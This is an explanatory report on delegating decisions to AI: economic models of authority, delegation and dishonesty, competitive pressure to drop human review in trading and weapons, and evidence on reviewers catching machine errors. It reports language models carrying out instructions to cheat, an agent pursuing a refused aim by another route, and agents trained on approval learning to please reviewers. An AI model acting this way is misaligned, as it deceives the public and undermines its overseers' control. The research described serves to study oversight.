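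Asking him for a number and subtracting 1,000 might work better still, but only until he expects it and adds 2,000. After enough rounds of this, she can learn only roughly what he knows. As the economists Foerster and Habermacher summarise the result, decision-makers often delegate to avoid losing information through communication.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the boss worse off, unless the boss and the subordinate have extremely different aims. A subordinate who faces a veto has reason to propose whatever will pass, so some of what he knows doesn't inform the decision. This suggests that a human veto has drawbacks as a safeguard.

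Neither result applies neatly to software. An ordinary credit-scoring model does not inflate its scores to offset an expected markdown by the bank. A bank that knows the model's bias can subtract it and keep the decision, so it has less reason to give up authority than it would with a human specialist. A reviewer with a veto over such a model spends time on reviews and reverses some decisions wrongly, but her veto doesn't lead the model to distort its output. But if developers train a system on its reviewers' approval, it may learn to produce what reviewers accept, which brings back the distortion that Dessein described.

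Organisations also lose some of their usual ways of managing a conflict of aims. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) groups these into incentives set before the work begins, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards, and notes that economists and lawyers developed all three for human agents. A bonus or the threat of dismissal has little effect on a program. Organisations therefore have to rely more on monitoring, whose cost is *r* in the review formula.

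### Why a firm might not want the best machine

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm with an employee and an AI system. The AI replaces the boss and finds the firm's best option with probability *q* at no cost. The employee must make an effort to find her own favourite option, which she does with probability *h*. If the AI has authority, the firm's expected payoff has the same form as the boss's in the original model, *qB* + (1 − *q*)*hαB*, where *α* again measures how far the employee's aims match the firm's.

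The employee's work matters only when the AI fails, so she has less reason to make an effort as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues say she is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

The effect can be large. In the paper's simplest version, *h* equals 1 − *q*. If *α* is 0.9, a firm with no AI gets 0.9*B*. If it gives authority to an AI that succeeds half the time, the employee's success rate falls to a half and the firm gets only 0.725*B*. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time before the firm is better off than with no AI. These figures show how a useful tool can lower the performance of the firm that buys it, though they overstate the employee's ability by assuming that she would always find a good option on her own.

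Giving the employee the final say restores some of her effort, because she then gets her favourite whenever she finds it. But in those cases the firm gets *αB* instead of *B*. The firm should therefore give the AI authority when the employee's aims are far from the firm's or the AI is nearly perfect. It should leave authority with the employee when her aims are close to the firm's, the AI is weak and her effort matters.

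Two of the paper's recommendations sound perverse. In some conditions, a firm should use a less reliable AI than it could have, to keep the employee alert. In others, it should let her decide but bias the AI towards options she dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them. The paper has no data, and a firm that wants alert staff has simpler methods, such as paying people for the errors they find. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey drew the milder lesson that organisations need to change how they motivate people whose jobs are partly done by AI.

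Holding a machine back is also harder than it was in 2020. The companies that Armstrong and Shah studied moved from building their own AI tools to buying them, and a firm that rents a model gets the vendor's improvements whether or not they suit its staff's incentives. The argument for holding back disappears once *q* is close to 1, so this reason for keeping human authority weakens as capability grows.

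Few researchers have tested any of this in workplaces. *From Automation to Augmentation* found only nine pieces of direct evidence on decision authority in the literature it reviewed.

### Aversion and appreciation

In the models so far, people delegate when it benefits them. Psychologists have doubted this since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which simple statistical rules predicted patients' outcomes about as well as clinicians did, or better. Clinicians mostly kept trusting their own judgement.

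In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reluctance algorithm aversion. Their participants could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed to forgive people's mistakes more easily than the model's. The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

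Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite effect in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. People gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes and most of Logg's had not.

People tend to prefer AI to a human when they think it is more capable and don't think the decision needs to take account of them as individuals. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer a person. A 2025 meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, covering 163 studies, found that this pattern accounts for many of the differences in people's preferences. These preferences would slow delegation in medicine and recruitment, even where the software is better, and speed it up in work such as fraud detection.

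Organisations need workers' trust in AI to match its accuracy, but the evidence suggests that it often may not. Huang and colleagues cite experiments and field studies in which workers relied more on AI advice when tasks were harder and less predictable, even where the AI was less accurate. They also cite evidence that checking weakens under time pressure and mental load. People may therefore delegate most where *e* is high and *d* is low, the reverse of what the review formula recommends.

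### Delegation and dishonesty

An organisation may also hand over a decision because it would rather not make it openly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which people saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. They randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do it. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated, honesty depended on how they gave instructions:

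- **Rules.** People who wrote down which number to report for each roll were honest about 75% of the time.
- **Examples.** About 50% of those who chose a set of past reports to train the program chose the honest one.
- **Goals.** Only about 15% of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" chose full accuracy.

The researchers expected people to cheat more when they didn't have to spell out the lie. But honesty also fell unexpectedly from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so even a small nudge could count as cheating, but the results held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead. The stakes were a few cents, so the percentages won't transfer to a company. The pattern is still worrying, because managers often steer software by setting a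 goal such as higher revenue.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and AI models. In the die game, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. In a tax game, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small difference.

Human and AI agents differed far more. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Adding an explicit ban on the specific lie to the end of the user's instruction reduced the models' compliance most, but someone has to write such a ban for each task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all long since superseded, so current rates could be quite different.

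Employees who refuse to carry out dishonest orders protect the public, and often the organisation too. The review formula leaves out this benefit. A firm that replaces these employees with software loses the protection unless the software refuses such orders as readily.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes bargaining games in which people acted more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation also helped in a game where a group must save enough together to avoid a shared loss. One likely reason these results differ from those of the die game is that contributing to the group can serve a player's own interest, while honesty in the die game only costs the player money.

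When Köbis and colleagues made delegation optional, about half of participants chose it, regardless of how they could give instructions. After trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future, even though the task was short and a little tedious, which should have made delegation more appealing. In a workplace, the employer usually makes this choice, so workers' preferences may have little effect.

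### What companies handed over

Between 2023 and 2025, Armstrong and Shah's group conducted dozens of interviews at more than 20 large employers in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, and met with more than 50. The companies gave AI particular tasks and did not try to hand over whole jobs. In most cases the software produced a draft and a person reviewed it. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, it drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. At the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, it drafted parts of applications for drug approval.

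Companies were selective. At one insurer, which the study calls Lambda, staff proposed more than 300 uses in 2023 and the company put about 30 into operation. The main exception to human review was routine questions from customers and employees. Some companies let software answer these by itself and send harder questions to staff, which broadly matches the review formula.

Some companies limited what the software could get wrong. A technology company called Zeta in the study used a language model to sort customers' questions but not to write the answers, because the company couldn't predict what the model would say. Instead, an older kind of program sent a fixed reply for each category. This lowered the error rate without a better model or any reviewers.

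Reviewing a draft takes expertise. A novice at Bristol Myers Squibb could not have used the drafting tool safely, because she could not have told whether its output was reliable. Yet many companies also wanted AI to help inexperienced staff perform like experienced ones. In the formula, these staff have the lowest *d*. Unless they learn as they use the tools, the company may end up with reviewers who can't tell whether a draft is reliable.

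Management did not choose all of the delegation. Some companies adopted AI tools because they assumed employees would use them anyway and wanted that use to be safe. Vendors also added AI features to software that companies already had, so neither the companies nor their workers had a choice about adopting them.

Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs linked to these uses and concluded that management decisions shape what AI does to jobs. Their sample supports this only in part. Most of the companies were large, established industry leaders, which have reputations to protect and can afford reviewers. The researchers also often spoke to managers instead of the people doing the checking, so they could report that a person still checked the work but not how many errors that person caught.

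Armstrong and Shah expected people to go on supervising most tasks, but they had mainly watched companies use software that wrote drafts, where it is easy to leave the last step to a person. The companies began to discuss AI agents only near the end of the research, with examples such as an agent that quotes an insurance price as soon as an application arrives.

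## How competition and speed remove people from decisions

Even if a bank's loan reviewers catch enough errors to justify their cost, the bank may have to drop them if a rival starts approving loans in seconds and takes its customers. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict human oversight will fall well behind those that cede substantial control to AI, and may become unable to compete at all, but they offer no measurements. Financial trading and war provide some evidence, because in both a delay of seconds or less can decide who wins.

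### A game with two players

Suppose firms A and B each choose whether to keep human review of their software's decisions. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B keeps review, firm A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. A does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if both firms see value in review, and each may regret the outcome.

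The result depends on who bears the losses from errors. A firm gains 1 by dropping review, whether its rival is careful or careless. If its unreviewed errors lose it an extra 1.5, dropping review leaves it with 2.5 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 0.5 instead of 1 against a careless one. Both firms then keep their reviewers even without a rule, because either would do worse by dropping them.

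If half of that 1.5 falls on the rival, as it might when one trader's mistake upsets a market that both use, the firm that drops review bears only 0.75 of the harm it causes and still comes out 0.25 ahead. When both drop review, each also bears half of the harm the other causes, and each ends up with 0.5. Harm to outsiders, such as customers or civilians, doesn't affect the firms' choice.

A shared rule can restore the better outcome if the expected penalty for dropping review exceeds 1. With a fine of 3, the regulator has to catch more than one violation in three. Both firms might welcome such a rule because it leaves each with 3, but a rule that binds only one firm leaves that firm with 1.

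Two firms that compete repeatedly may keep their reviewers without a regulator, if each keeps its own for as long as the other does. A firm that breaks this arrangement gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. With these payoffs, the arrangement can hold if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. But it works only if each firm can see whether the other still has its reviewers.

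### Trading faster than people can react

A person takes roughly 200 milliseconds to react to something on a screen. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two securities that track the same US share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved, a trader could profit by dealing in the other security before its price caught up. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, so even in 2005 a firm that asked a person to approve each order would have missed most opportunities.

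The profit per opportunity hardly changed over those years. Firms spent heavily on speed, including about $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time between the two cities from 16 to 13 milliseconds, but they mostly took the same profits from one another. The economists described this race as a prisoner's dilemma.

Competition removed people from decisions about individual trades, but people still choose the strategies, decide how much money to risk and can switch the system off. Competitive pressure was strongest on firms whose profits depend on being first. A pension fund that plans to hold a share for ten years loses very little if its manager thinks about the purchase overnight, even if software then places the order.

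### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, a fund manager had begun selling 75,000 index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

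An automatic mechanism at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Some shares kept falling, a few to a cent, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades afterward. The causes are still disputed. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

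During the crash, many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply so that staff could review what was happening, and some of these firms then stopped trading. This was prudent for each firm, but together they left the market with fewer buyers. The exchange's pause avoided this problem because it stopped everyone trading the contract at once.

Knight Capital, a large US broker, bore most of the cost of its own software error in 2012. On August 1, the firm installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had an old, defective function. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse. Knight needed rescue money within days and agreed to a merger before the end of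 the year.

Losses like Knight's give trading firms a strong reason to test their software. But the firms didn't go back to having a person approve each order, because waiting for approval would make them miss short-lived trades every day, while losses that large are rare.

### Limits that apply to everyone

Regulators responded to the flash crash with rules for the whole market. In June 2010 they began introducing trading pauses for individual shares, which they later replaced with price bands outside which a share cannot trade. A separate set of circuit breakers, first adopted after the crash of 1987, now halts all US share trading when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. The 7% circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time. During such a halt, a trader can stop and think without losing business to a faster rival.

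Pre-trade controls act earlier, before orders reach the market. Since 2011, US brokers have had to automatically block orders that exceed set credit limits or look like mistakes. As in the game, a shared rule does little if nobody checks that firms obey it. This one was already in force when Knight failed, and in 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

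Circuit breakers can also do harm. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price the funds that hold them. China suspended its new market-wide breaker in January 2016 after four trading days, amid concern that investors were rushing to sell before it closed the market.

Neither kind of control returns the decision on each trade to a person. Regulators and firms set the limits in advance, and software enforces them faster than people could. For decisions this fast, such limits may be the only kind of control available.

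In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might all sell at once during market stress. It also raised the possibility that a model could learn that such stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. But in a survey published in November 2024 by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms described only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees US brokers, listed acting without human validation and approval among the risks of AI agents.

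### Missile defence and nuclear launch

Armed forces have automated some decisions about firing weapons for decades, most notably in missile defence. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 28 kilometres away, and the missile flies at 700 metres a second, the crew has 40 seconds to respond. It may need to stop several missiles at once and leave time for a second shot. Approving each shot may take too long to save the ship, so defensive systems can find and fire at targets by themselves while an operator supervises.

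An air defence system that fires by mistake may only waste an interceptor, but it can also hit friendly aircraft. In 2003, US Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three people. The armed forces still kept the automatic modes, presumably because some missiles would get through without them.

Launching nuclear weapons faster gains a country little, and launching by mistake could destroy it. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves a president only minutes to respond. But submarines hidden at sea would survive the attack, so a country can wait and still retaliate. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

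With nuclear weapons, a side that drops human control stands to lose far more from an error than it gains in speed. This depends on having weapons that can survive a first strike. In the 1980s the Soviet Union, which feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack, built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if they were killed. Most accounts say that it still relied on a crew in a bunker. If new sensors made submarines easy to find, the pressure to automate retaliation would probably grow.

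### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

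Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The weapons need realistic testing against opponents who adapt. They must also stay within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off or ask the operator for more input.

Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" don't need this senior review if they fire only at objects, not people. The department has relaxed its procedure where a delay would be most dangerous. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or software that isn't itself a weapon system.

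The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, but some of the rules may be secret because the memorandum also called for a classified annex. The memorandum justifies faster adoption partly by claiming that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), senior defence officials have similarly said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

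Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a rushed rewrite of the directive would cut testing. In a June letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version limited human judgement over the use of force. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA, concerns notification when the department waives the directive's requirements.

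A Senate committee went further in June and approved a bill that would put much of the directive into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The bill would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. The department's testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. It was uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill.

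### AI in targeting

The war in Ukraine shows how competition can remove people from decisions even when people are fast enough to make them. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones depend on a radio link to a pilot and are usually lost if the enemy jams it. A drone that can find its target without the link keeps working. Each strike by a small piloted drone also takes three to six people, so an army short of soldiers has another reason to automate.

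Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine in the war in Ukraine. It's less clear how far either side has gone beyond that. CSIS states that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. Later in the same paper, it argues that the United States must hurry because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The case for hurrying is weaker if the first statement is right.

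The United States uses AI mainly to process intelligence and propose targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven Smart System, its intelligence and targeting software, a formal programme. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon had recently used AI systems in its operations in Venezuela and Iran. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a new targeting doctrine approved in April gives AI a larger role in designating targets.

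None of these accounts establishes how many targets the software proposed, or how often officers rejected them. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the officers who approved the strikes had real or only formal authority over them.

CSIS also finds a gap in the directive. People usually apply its definition to drones and munitions, but the software that assigns their targets may soon be able to choose and strike targets without an operator. The paper proposes treating that software as a weapon system too. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for the smaller change of tightening the definitions of terms that officials and commentators often confuse.

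### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies that supply AI to the military can also set limits on its use. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which it argued current models weren't reliable enough to control. The Defense Department replied that it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a supplier restrict lawful uses.

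The department rejected Anthropic's terms on February 27. It then took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company, including labelling it a supply-chain risk. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may be too strong, since the two sides were also arguing about who should set the limits. Many people who want strict limits would still rather have an elected government set them than a company.

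Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. As the game predicts, a supplier that insisted on a limit lost business to a rival. But OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, so it's hard to say how much restraint was lost. Requiring human responsibility may still allow strikes that no person approved, because a commander can be responsible for them.

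The June memorandum settled part of the argument in the government's favour. It directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system that personnel depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a tool during an operation. It also means that a supplier that discovers misuse can't stop it by switching the system off.

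### What the United States and China have agreed

An agreement between rival states could serve as the shared rule in the game. The two largest military powers have made two statements about human control, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). US national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's official summary included the same point. The commitment therefore appears in each government's own account of the meeting, not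 in a treaty. The American text doesn't define human control or provide for inspections.

The second statement is much broader, and the public knows of it mainly from one official's account. In a television interview on November 20, after talks in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's own account, which Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

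*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Being "involved" could also mean very little. An officer who chooses the area a drone may search is involved in the attack, even if the drone picks the target.

Outsiders can check what the governments published but can hardly check whether either side complies. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but not the software setting that makes a weapon wait for human approval, which an army could change overnight. The nuclear commitment may survive without inspections because a country that broke it would mainly endanger itself. The broader promise needs verification much more because it covers battlefield decisions in which one side could gain by cheating.

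Other governments don't yet agree on a standard either. Britain's is "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control".

Meanwhile, the United States is preparing for more autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command to be ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027. The memo is dated November 30, ten days after Bessent's interview. Autonomous weapons can have supervisors, so the plan is consistent with his account. But the command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones, and every extra operator makes that harder.

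### Where competition forces delegation

Competition forces people out of a decision when waiting for them would lose the contest and the side that acts first bears too little of the harm from its errors to hold back. Trades on short-lived opportunities and missile interception meet both conditions, and drones under heavy jamming increasingly do. Nuclear launch does not, as long as each side can retaliate after an attack.

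Speed matters less for most decisions in offices and government departments. An employer rarely loses a good applicant because a person spent an hour on the file. Competition can still remove the reviewer because her salary adds to the firm's costs, but that pressure is slower and easier to resist. A company can review only the doubtful cases, or charge customers more for human attention. A regulator can require review from every firm in the industry without making the service impossible. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is therefore most convincing where speed decides the outcome. Elsewhere, whether it holds depends on how much cheaper the unreviewed service is, and on whether customers or regulators make firms pay for its mistakes.

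## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Banks, hospitals and governments that use software to make decisions often promise that a person will check the results. These checks help little unless the reviewer catches a useful share of the errors (*d* in the review formula) without overturning too many correct decisions. In studies of schools, hospitals, job centres and child-protection offices, reviewers improved on the software's decisions in some places and made them worse in others.

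### How attention fails

Automation bias can make people miss a problem or act on a false alarm. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without. When the aid gave bad advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the other instruments showed it was wrong.

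Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. A colleague's suggestion can have the same effect as a machine's, so anchoring doesn't require special trust in machines.

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as the machine improves. If so, a bank that tested its loan reviewers when its software made many errors would overestimate the share they catch after the software improves.

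Some reviewers have more material than they can read, so they fall back on shortcuts such as trusting fluent writing. When nearly every request should be approved, people may start to approve without looking, which software developers call approval fatigue.

### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that AI agents combine all of these problems. While working on her own task, the user must also judge each of the agent's actions, keep track of its plan, and follow reasoning and output that appear faster than she can read. They add that long use of such systems weakens the attention and skill needed to supervise them.

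Mitchell and colleagues' direct evidence on agents comes mainly from two 2026 studies of software developers. In one, which Passi co-wrote, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also grew distant from the code, which made even simple faults harder to fix. The other found early evidence that engineers mostly respond to coding agents with quick, automatic judgements. This is evidence of shallow checking, but Mitchell and colleagues don't report how many errors the developers missed.

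Other parts of the argument rest on research much older than AI agents. The claim that operators lose track of an automated process and can't take over when it fails comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay on industrial automation and from experiments in the 1990s. The evidence on boredom comes from a 2013 study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Human attention has not changed since then, so much of this probably applies to supervising AI agents too. But a developer can often test an agent's work before using it, while someone supervising a moving vehicle has to notice the problem in time.

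The paper's support for approval fatigue is weaker. It cites an Anthropic engineering post, a working paper on ways to trap agents, the unmanned-vehicle study and an anonymous website. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) has better evidence, from 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and for some users the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the sample consists of reported problems, it doesn't show how often users stop a bad action.

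Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people may keep approving an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, even if they trust it no more than before. Experienced users' heavy use of automatic approval in Claude Code is therefore weaker evidence of trust. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Refusing a command is a weak form of control if the agent can pursue the same aim another way.

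*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that the only alternative to permission prompts in commercial agents is often a second AI model that approves actions for the user, who may have little or no control over it.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that training agents on their reviewers' approval could weaken oversight further, though this is still a hypothesis. They suggest that tired reviewers may reward confidently worded, easily skimmed summaries that make errors harder for the next reviewer to see.

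### The same wrong mark with two labels

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether experts treat a machine's mistake differently from a person's. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise with five answers and a list of which were right. Someone had supposedly already given the work 5 out of 10.

That mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark. The table shows how far these marks were, on average, from the deserved mark.

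| | Mark labelled as a colleague's | Mark labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh** (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| **Too generous** (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label left teachers further from the fair mark, by a raw difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

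The difference between the labels was smaller than the error that remained under either one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. When the mark was harsh, teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague were still 1.38 points off on average, although the list made the correct mark almost obvious. Anchoring is a likely cause, but the experiment can't confirm it because every teacher saw a suggested mark. Some teachers may also have had their own views on how to convert four right answers into a grade.

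The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The effect wasn't detectable among older or less confident teachers, but the estimates overlap too much to be sure that the groups differ. Still, schools shouldn't assume that the teachers who are keenest to use AI will be the best at checking its work.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. That explanation is less secure than the main result, because they asked about the grader's ability only after teachers had given their marks, and teachers generally rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm. The student was also fictional, and each teacher marked only one exercise, so the experiment doesn't measure fatigue.

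### Child-protection teams with a risk score

Reviewers did better in some American child-protection agencies, where staff must decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial involving 4,681 children in a Colorado county. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams making this decision could see a risk score from 1 to 20. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. It did not reflect the new allegation, which the team heard in full before looking at the score. The team, usually about five people, then discussed the case until everyone agreed, and could ignore the score.

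Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A broader index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also lower, and that difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046).

The teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, without investigating more of them, since children whose cases they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries more often in the families they did visit. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the team noted that it was uncertain.

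Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated when teams could see the score, so the teams did not get these results by following it. An earlier draft reported that teams with the tool investigated fewer high-risk families. Grimon and Mills now attribute that finding to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool, and they have removed those cases. The trial is therefore no longer evidence that workers acted against the score. The workers' notes suggest that the score instead directed their attention. Teams that could see it wrote more about who lived in the household and, for children with higher scores, about recent changes.

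The law ruled out testing the algorithm on its own, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favoured the algorithm. For example, if workers visited a child whom the algorithm would have passed over, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. Teams with the tool still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families.

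This is good evidence that people and software together can do better than people alone. It's much weaker evidence that people will keep improving on software, because the designers had left the allegation out of the score. The team might have less to add to a newer system that could read the allegation.

### Why the results differ between agencies

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, also found benefits in a trial covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. These supervisors acted on high scores, while the Colorado teams mostly used theirs to decide what to discuss, so neither following a score nor departing from it is a reliable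 sign of good judgement.

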